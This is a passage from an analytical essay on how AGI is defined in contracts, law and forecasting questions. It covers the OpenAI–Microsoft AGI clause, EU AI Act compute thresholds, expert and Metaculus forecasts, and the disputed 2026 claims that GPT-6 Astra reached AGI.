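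A profit threshold makes sense in a contract because it ensures that investors get their return before they lose their rights, but it is a very poor measure of intelligence. Apple makes about $100 billion in profit a year, largely by selling phones. And if five companies built equally brilliant machines, competition might push prices so low that none of them made much profit.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it and Microsoft would now require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI, but it did not name the experts or describe the standard they would apply. Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, so an early verdict would benefit OpenAI at Microsoft's expense.

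Meanwhile, the heads of both companies were playing down the term AGI. The Decoder notes that Altman had called it "not a super useful term" that August. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred to aim for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would define what that meant when the time came.

In a joint statement in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms that did not depend on either.

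| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | A share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Where OpenAI may sell access to its models | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI, for software developers | On any company's cloud |

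The announcement of April 2026 does not mention AGI. It describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this that the clause was dead, and The Decoder also reported its end. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed this in September. According to Android Authority, he told reporters that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The two companies had tried a verbal definition, a sum of money and a panel of experts before they settled on dates.

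### What the law defines

Lawmakers have a harder task than Microsoft and OpenAI, which could name a referee and renegotiate when the terms no longer suited them. A law applies to companies that never agreed to it and that may face fines under it, so those companies must be able to find out beforehand whether it covers what they are about to do. This rules out a definition like that of transformative AI, because the duties would begin only after the upheaval they were supposed to prevent. Any definition by ability is also difficult to use, since developers don't know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it.

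The most widely used legal definition, the OECD's, sets no required level of ability. As revised in 2023, it defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The system does this for "explicit or implicit objectives". The 2019 version required "human-defined objectives". That wording fits a route planner but not a language model, whose objectives come partly from the text it learned from. The OECD adds that AI systems vary in their autonomy and in their adaptiveness, meaning how much they can change after deployment.

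The definition in the European Union's AI Act (2024) follows this wording closely. A system must have some autonomy but only "may" be adaptive, so a model that learns nothing after its release still counts. The definition also sets no minimum level of performance, so a spam filter that misses half the spam counts just as much as one that catches all of it.

Whether a system counts as AI under this definition depends mostly on whether it "infers". The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so an ordinary thermostat is not an AI system, but one that learns its owner's habits probably is. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude some systems that use classical search methods, such as a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions with hand-made rules. Deep Blue worked largely this way, so it might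 not count as AI under European law, even though it is near the top of the narrow column in Morris and colleagues' grid.

The Act also has a category for broad systems, the "general-purpose AI model", which displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act does not list the tasks or set a pass mark, so a developer could not be sure from these words alone whether a model qualified. The Commission therefore offers a rule of thumb. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetical operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with ten times as many operations is still not general-purpose, because it can only transcribe speech.

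There is a stricter category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs here if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can estimate the number before they start, because training a typical language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of text. With 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this comes to:

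6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

The model would be general-purpose but below the limit for systemic risk. Training it on twice as much text would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the limit. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the limit or of learning that it will, which can be long before anyone has tested the finished model.

The amount of computing used to train a model is only an indirect measure of its ability, and it becomes less reliable over time. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so stronger models gradually fall below a fixed limit. Under the Act, a developer whose model exceeds the limit must report it but may argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also add models below the limit or change the limit itself. Officials can correct the initial classification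 by looking at what the model does.

In September 2025 the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Their bill defines an artificial superintelligence as a system that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, matches or exceeds people in most cognitive domains, and could modify itself in ways that escape human control. Its performance standard is much lower than Bostrom's and closer to what most writers call AGI. The condition about self-modification would also be hard for an inspector to check, because it concerns what a system might do.

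The bill would require evaluation of "advanced" AI systems, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer's duties wouldn't depend on those judgements. California's law on frontier AI, also from September 2025, uses the same threshold.

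## How far does the choice of definition move a forecast?

A forecast of AGI predicts when something will happen, so changing the definition of AGI changes the date, even if the forecaster's view of the technology stays the same. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when machines would be able to do the tasks that humans do for pay. The median forecast gave a 50% chance of machines being able to do 90% of those tasks within 25 years, but raising the threshold to 99% doubled the time to 50 years.

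Few comparisons isolate the effect of the definition this well, because two forecasts usually also differ in their wording, in who made them and in what AI could do at the time.

### Every task or every occupation

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Some forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labor", the point when unaided machines could do every occupation "better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told both groups to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

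The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines beating people at every task by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116. Earlier surveys in the series found similar gaps.

| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast dates for machines doing every task and every occupation should be close. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey, calls the two questions "logically similar". An occupation consists of tasks. A nurse, for example, gives injections, notices when a patient is getting worse and decides whom to see first, and fitting these tasks together is also a task. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could therefore do every occupation.

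Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several explanations, which their other results help to test. One is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Suppose researchers saw a 20% chance of a disaster that would permanently end AI research. Their forecast for full automation would then reach a 50% chance only when the forecast without disruption reached 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That would delay the date, but probably by much less than 69 years.

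Another possible explanation is that the word "occupations" made people think of physical work. But the researchers expected a robot to be able to wire a new house within 17 years (by 2040). Among the jobs they thought would be automated last, the two most common categories were computing and mathematics, and science.

A third explanation fits the results better, which is that people who forecast "every task" may not have thought about difficult cases. People who forecast full automation first had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an especially difficult job. The survey's forecast for machines solving a long-standing problem in mathematics was 27 years, or 2050, which is three years later than its forecast for machines being better than people at every task.

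People may also have forecast when employers would actually replace their workers, despite the instruction about adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and people checked, makes the same mistake when it describes the 2116 date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If the last two explanations are right, most of the 69-year gap comes from how people understood the questions, and very little from a real difference between the two events.

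The form of the question also affected the forecasts, even when the definition stayed the same. Half the researchers gave the years in which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half gave the chance for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For machines that beat people at every task, the forecast chance reached 50% after 17 years in the first group and 34 in the second.

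All these dates are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers expected machines to need 22 years to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, but GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics by July 2026.

### The expert panel of 2026

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that public arguments about AI rarely produce forecasts precise enough to be proved false, so they collect such forecasts every month from 339 experts. In April and May 2026, the panel made forecasts about AGI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

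The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The definition uses the standard of professionals in 2025, so that people who work with AI can't keep raising it.

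The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster, from a group of people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, expected it in 2047.

The experts' date of 2050 assumes that the event will happen this century, which they give an 80% chance. On that assumption, they give it a 50% chance by 2050, so the overall chance by then is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, somewhere between 2050 and 2065, the year by which the experts put the conditional chance at 75%. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from two questions.

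The 2026 panel gave a later date than the 2023 survey for an event that is easier in most respects. The panel's definition of AGI requires no physical work, and it allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job and to cost more than a person. These looser requirements can't explain the later date, but the need for a majority of experts to agree that AGI has arrived might explain some of it, since that could take years.

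The panel also seems to have expected slow progress. METR measures software tasks by the hours an expert needs to do them, and estimates the longest task an AI can complete with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Forecasts in an earlier round had also been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the panel's median forecasts for scores on a set of hard programming problems as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the set soon after that round closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found that superforecasters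 had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who takes part. It has separate questions for "weakly general" and "general" AI, each with four tests that a single system must pass.

| | Weakly general | General |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, against judges who try to unmask it |
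| Language and knowledge | Work out what pronouns refer to in the Winograd Schema Challenge | Average 90% on questions from many academic and professional subjects |
| Problem solving | Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics SAT, from images, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a set called APPS, at the first attempt |
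| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using a robot body |

In mid-2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI, so the stricter definition added a little over three years. The estimate for the general AI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), moved from October 2033 in November 2025 to 15 April 2030 in November 2026.

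Between October 2025 and mid-2026, the forecast date for general AI moved nearly three years earlier, while the date for weakly general AI moved 19 days later. One would expect news of faster progress to bring both dates forward. The easier question is probably held up by details that have little to do with how capable the models are.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) summarises a claim by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, that models had already passed three of the four weaker tests. By his account, GPT-4.5 had passed the conversation test, GPT-3 the pronoun test and GPT-4 the SAT, and only the Atari game remained. But the question requires a single system that can pass all four. The SAT condition has also become hard to verify. Old exam papers are common on the internet and companies seldom publish their training data, so a model could get every answer right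 without anyone being able to show that it hadn't trained on the exam.

The video game is a fairer obstacle, since it tests learning from limited practice. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games suggests that current models could learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, but someone still has to run the test, and the game is played in real time, while ARC Prize's games are turn-based.

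Metaculus has made the knowledge condition in its general AI question easier, and models have met it. Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a 90% average and at least 75% in every subject. By February 2026, Metaculus required only the 90% average, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. Dropping the 75% minimum was sensible, because the answer key for some subjects contains so many errors that a perfect student could fall below it. Models now solve much harder programming problems than those in APPS, but developers seldom report scores on such an old set.

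The conversation test has a different flaw, which is that a judge can spot the machine by asking for something that companies train their models to refuse, such as a string of insults. To pass, a machine would have to pretend to be human and ignore its usual rules, and few companies want to sell a machine like that. Of the four conditions, the model car is probably the hardest to meet, and it may be the main reason the date is still 2030.

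Forecasters may not always have the tests in mind. In mid-2026 Metaculus also had a median forecast of 28 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligence. Added to the median date for weak AGI, September 2027, this puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the date for general AI. This order could make sense if a superintelligence doesn't have to pass the general AI test of assembling a model car. It is at least as likely that different people answered the two questions, which had 357 and about 1,900 forecasters, and that many of them thought mostly about the titles.

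### The forecasts of late 2026

On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives “Minimal AGI” before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). In October, The Free Press Journal's *“It's Soon”* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives no date for AGI. It instead forecasts a "Superhuman AI Researcher" and a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much.

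| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | A system that can do the cognitive tasks most people can do | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
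| Metaculus | One system that passes the four tests for general AI | Median of April 2030 |

Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts differ by a year or two, but they may hold the same view of progress, because Hassabis is forecasting a more capable machine. Constantin reports that the institute they run together expects the remaining gaps in AI's abilities to close soon.

Legg and the most confident of the AI Futures Project forecasters both give a 65% chance before 2028, but Legg's forecast is for minimal AGI and the other is for a machine that beats top experts at virtually everything. Such a machine could also do nearly everything most people can, so minimal AGI should be at least as likely by any given date. Legg could give both events 65% only if he thought that either both would arrive before 2028 or neither would. Unless he holds that odd view, the AI Futures forecaster must be more optimistic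 than he is about the pace of progress.

A headline can make these events even harder to tell apart. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that month that "superintelligent AI" might arrive in 2027. A superhuman AI researcher need not be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, since it might be hopeless at law or medicine.

### Definitions or progress?

Two forecasters disagree about progress if they give different forecasts for the same event, or if one gives a harder event an earlier date than the other gives an easier one. The 2026 panel and the AI Futures Project disagree in the second way. The panel's figures imply about a 20% chance (80% of 25%) that by 2039 a system will outperform good professionals at most office work. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that by the end of 2027 a system will outperform top experts at virtually everything. The project's definition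 sets no limit on cost, which makes its event slightly easier to reach, but the definitions can't account for a gap this large.

Forecasts also change over time when the definition stays the same. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August he gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November the whole group thought it likely in 2027.

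The November change came mainly from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. The group's own model had put the chance of such a large acceleration by then below 4%. Its methods still gave dates for the same milestone ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

People can also agree on the definition and on the next year's test results but disagree about what the results mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that, in a survey of forecasts for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, has one of the longest timelines and has argued that AGI is decades away. High scores need not lead quickly to machines that can do whole jobs. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions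 explain only some of the disagreement, because people in the same organisation with the same training and data often reach very different views.

### What forecasters need from a definition

A forecast can turn out right or wrong only if someone states the test before the event. The Metaculus questions have faults, but they state their tests clearly enough that people who disagree about much else can agree on whether a robot has assembled a model car. But when Metaculus dropped a condition from the knowledge test, it changed what the earlier forecasts had been about.

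Someone must also judge whether a test has been passed. Metaculus accepts a public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. The second option lets companies influence an answer they may profit from. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the outcome depended on whether "industry experts" agreed, and one trader refused to bet on that basis because they considered such experts biased. The 2026 panel judges its own question by majority, which is a clear rule, but it means that members are partly forecasting one another's opinions.

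The rule for partial success can matter as much as the tests. Metaculus treats a system that passes three tests out of four like one that passes none. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of passing each test by 2030. If the results are independent, its chance of passing all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If a system that passes one test always passes the others, the chance stays at 80%. Adding tests therefore tends to make the forecast date later, even when each test is easy. Reporting the number of tests passed would avoid this, but it would give several dates instead of one.

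An exact definition loses some of what people wanted to know. A machine might do all office work and put millions out of work, yet fail to qualify as general on Metaculus because it couldn't control a robot. Metaculus's tests may also be too weak. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the first system to pass would not deserve the name AGI, although only seven people had traded. Newspapers and slide shows usually give a forecast's date without the tests, and readers take it as a date for whatever they mean by AGI.

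### Several milestones instead of one

Forecasting several milestones avoids some of these losses, because each can concern something people need to prepare for. An automated coder would matter most to software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher might greatly speed up AI development, and an AI better than the top experts could take over all white-collar work.

Forecasts about milestones also make it possible to tell sooner who forecasts well. AGI will arrive at most once, so if one forecaster gives it a 70% chance by some date and another gives it 60%, the outcome will tell them almost nothing about which of them was better calibrated. With a hundred separate questions, luck would typically shift the share of events that happened by about five percentage points, so a ten-point difference between forecasters would begin to be detectable.

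In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, against measurable progress in 2025. They found that this progress had run at about 65% of the speed they had predicted, and later data raised the figure to about 75%. If they had predicted only that AGI would arrive by 2027, they could not have graded the prediction until the end of 2027.

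Some milestones are still hard to observe. A company is unlikely to dismiss all its engineers to find out whether it would rather keep the AI, and its managers may have commercial reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead originally used METR's measurements of task length to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they prefer to use how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies, because nobody knows what length of task would be enough, or whether any finite length would be. The speed-up is more clearly connected to the milestone, but some of the figures come from engineers' own estimates, which may be too high.

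## Did the systems of 2026 meet these definitions?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can operate a computer much as a person does, on 3 September 2026. At a briefing before the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Fortune, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. People then argued over whether Astra's test results amounted to AGI more than over the results themselves.

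### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman's claim was less specific than the headlines suggested. He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This claim is more about a period than about one model. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, compares it to the start of the smartphone era, which began even though the first smartphone lacked some features of later ones. No test of Astra could refute the claim, because if Astra failed, the next model might still cross the threshold.

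Huang did name a model, but he had already said "I think we've achieved AGI" on Lex Fridman's podcast in March. AGI can't have arrived in September if it already existed in March, unless the word's meaning had changed, which it probably had. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Fridman had defined AGI as an AI that could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. Huang pointed out that the company would not have to stay worth that much. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that Huang's September post didn't mention this test.

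Accounts differ on whether Brockman had a definition in mind. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, found no definition in either man's statement. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman used the phrase "generally smarter than humans" and attributes it to OpenAI's Charter, although the Charter's definition concerns economically valuable work. The phrase would not settle much as a definition, because it doesn't specify which humans a system must be smarter than, or at which tasks.

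The Next Web also points out that Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips for Astra and had invested $30 billion in the company in February. Huang's commercial interest is a reason to want evidence from someone else, though it doesn't make his claim false. Gary Marcus complained within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society set the public evidence about Astra beside the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Turing's. It ran no tests of its own. Its list includes Nilsson's employment test, the coffee test, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's interactive test, the Levels of AGI grid, video games, robotics and driving. It also gives OpenAI's own figures for Astra, including these:

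| Test | What the model has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks by typing commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions from many subjects | 57.2% |
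| AutomationBench | Carry out office workflows | 41.4% |

These percentages don't show on their own how Astra compares with people. Few people could answer even a tenth of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, so a score of 57.2% there may be further above a typical adult's than 72.6% is on computer tasks. But the scores do show that Astra's abilities were uneven. It came close to full marks on problems with a definite answer, but failed more than half the time on office routines that people are paid to do every day.

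The clearest success in the comparison is on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median person. AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society that these games measure "a very specific part of AGI" and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

The society could cite only "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier OpenAI models, for the Turing test and the Lovelace test. A machine passes the Lovelace test by originating something that its designers can't account for. Other proposed abilities had not been directly evaluated on Astra. Some tests, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, need a robot, so scores for operating a computer can't replace them.

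### Why another model's proof doesn't count

Within days of the two men's statements, OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra only put it into a formal language and verified it. But many readers took the announcement as further evidence that Astra was an AGI.

Generality becomes very easy to reach if the achievements of several systems can be added together. A company that owned a chess engine, a translation program and a calculator could claim to have one machine that plays chess, translates and adds, although each of the three does only one of these things. A claim about Astra therefore has to rest on what Astra itself did. The internal model might be a separate candidate for AGI, since Morris and colleagues would judge a system by its abilities whether or not anyone has released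 it. But a proof is evidence of performance at mathematics, not of breadth.

The same rule applies to evidence against Astra. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", and described asking GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It did the job, but he had to watch over it for three hours. His experience is only indirect evidence about Astra, and so is an earlier model's success in a Turing test. The Turing test result is still better evidence than the internal model's proof, because a new model usually keeps its predecessor's abilities but may lack those of a stronger model.

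OpenAI's Charter does allow for several systems, so the internal model and Astra might satisfy it together.

### Ten tasks for a bet

Marcus judged Huang's claim by ten tasks that he had set out in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of the tasks by that date. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They left out physical tasks, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in hardware.

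They describe four of the tasks as ones an ordinary adult might manage, two as expert work and four as the limit of human ability. In the order of their list, the groups are:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
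| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of program code without bugs |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

An ordinary adult could do at most four of the ten tasks. Someone who was also an excellent lawyer and programmer could do six, and would still need two from the last row to reach eight. Hardly anyone could pass. The list is therefore much better for confirming that a machine is general than for denying it, because a machine could do fewer than eight of the tasks and still be more versatile than any person. Roytburg's article presents the list as describing what a well-educated adult can do, but that is true of fewer than half the tasks.

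According to 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*, an anonymous web page, Marcus thought Astra had met only one or two of the ten. Public evidence partly supports a claim to two. Astra did very well on ARC Prize's games, but these are small and turn-based, while the bet requires "almost any" new video game. It also formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, but the bet requires success with all of twenty papers from different areas of mathematics. A panel of judges will decide, which may take months. They can accept some tailoring of a system to a task, using around $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but not ten completely separate systems.

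### The case that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, three years before Brockman and Huang did. Their evidence was that the language models of the time could do many things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser quotes Agüera y Arcas as saying, "We got AGI when we started to have language". He suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains access to a much wider range of abilities.

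Musser points out that human beings are a poor model for this. People with brain damage can lose their language and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so language and reasoning are largely separate in people. Agüera y Arcas answers that the two are not cleanly separated in language models.

This view deserves more respect than it usually gets, because it uses "general" to mean the opposite of "narrow", as Legg did when he suggested the word. The definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book also set no level of performance. Morris and colleagues objected that the models' answers weren't reliable enough, but this adds a requirement about quality that the word "general" doesn't contain. Anyone who accepts the argument, though, also has to accept that the AGI era began with models much weaker than Astra, and that Astra's launch in September 2026 was only an improvement in performance.

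Goertzel himself doesn't think AGI has arrived. He told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do on his own, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. A machine that could do everything one capable researcher can would meet many definitions, so his objection must depend mainly on creativity, which his book's definition didn't mention. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet or use so much computing power. He says it would be more compact than people and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. Like Chollet, Bach judges a system by what went into it as well as by what it can do.

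The consultancy Forrester also thinks AGI is here. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies a definition that the company had already published in August 2025. The definition requires software that acts autonomously towards goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building its own tools. Forrester found that Astra clearly builds tools, since it wrote programs for unfamiliar games while playing them. It learns new skills, but forgets them when the session ends. It collaborates only weakly, because it doesn't adapt to a colleague over months.

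Forrester concludes that Astra has reached "competent AGI", the lowest of its four stages. But a system at this stage only has to work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", while Forrester's own definition of AGI calls for autonomy and work "across domains". Forrester therefore reached its verdict partly by setting the first stage below its own definition. Under most of the definitions discussed so far, such a system would be narrow, or at least a tool.

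### Astra and each qualifier

Astra's standing under the main definitions is as follows, with results from its successor GPT-6.2 Astra where these are the ones available.

| Definition or qualifier | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Pursues goals in many environments (Legg and Hutter) | To a high degree, but there is no pass mark |
| Directs itself (Goertzel and Pennachin's book) | Not shown |
| Breadth alone (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes, as GPT-4 did |
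| Learns any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Yes on one family of games; otherwise unknown |
| Has all the abilities of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Probably not, because of memory |
| Can do what most people can (Legg's minimal AGI) | No, but not by much |
| Outperforms people at most valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Not shown, and the evidence is mostly against it |
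| Builds a company worth $1 billion (Fridman) | No known case |
| Transforms society | Not yet |
| Exceeds the computing limit in the EU's AI Act | Almost certainly |

Astra plainly behaves as if it had goals. In the ARC games it had to work out the goal for itself, which a chess engine doesn't have to do. ARC Prize found that it also made up its own shorthand for recording the rules and its unfinished plans. These results don't show how fully Astra uses its abilities on a long task. Everitt and colleagues' score would measure that, but they tested only much older models.

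It is harder to say whether Astra directs itself, because OpenAI doesn't want it to. Brockman told Stratechery that human judgement, oversight and control should be maintained "forever". Astra might still have the ability to direct itself, but ordinary use under such control will provide little evidence either way.

Memory is Astra's main obstacle under Hendrycks and colleagues' list of ten abilities. If Astra scored zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-5 did, it would get only 90% even with full marks on the other nine. But Astra can write notes and read them later. Brockman considers it a detail whether memories are stored in the network or in a scratchpad, as long as the whole system learns and adapts. Burnell and colleagues, who would test a system together with its tools, might agree.

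A machine reaches Legg's minimal AGI only if people can't find ordinary tasks that they do better than it does. GPT-6.2 Astra fails this test because it was inconsistent on a few families of easy questions in Kelly and colleagues' exam. Legg's own statements fit this result. In September, Constantin reports, he called the announcement of AGI premature, and in late November he still treated minimal AGI as not yet reached.

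OpenAI's Charter sets a higher standard, and OpenAI published little that bears directly on whether Astra meets it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch left out one of the company's own tests of economic work. Astra's score of 41.4% on office workflows doesn't mean that it could do 41.4% of office work, and some people would fail many of the same workflows. But it would be surprising if a system that failed more than half of them outperformed people at most of the work employers pay for. The case that Astra meets the Charter's standard is much weaker if manual work counts too.

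Gil Luria, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, says Fridman's billion-dollar company is still "a hypothetical". He thinks Astra could build one in theory, but he is waiting to see a business that one person has built with an AI, or that an AI agent has built alone.

Nobody can tell yet whether AI of this kind will transform society, but we can ask whether investors expect it to. Share prices give mixed evidence. On the first day of trading after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell by 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose by 15%. Halperin prefers to look at real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. When people expect to be much richer, they have less reason to save, and businesses want to borrow more, so rates should rise. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates. If investors expected growth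 of 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%.

They are nowhere near that, and they hardly moved when Astra was released. Real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, which Halperin attributes partly to spending on data centres. He also cites a study by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that long-term US government bond yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. This evidence shows that investors were not behaving as if Huang's announcement meant a second industrial revolution. They may be wrong about what Astra can do, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

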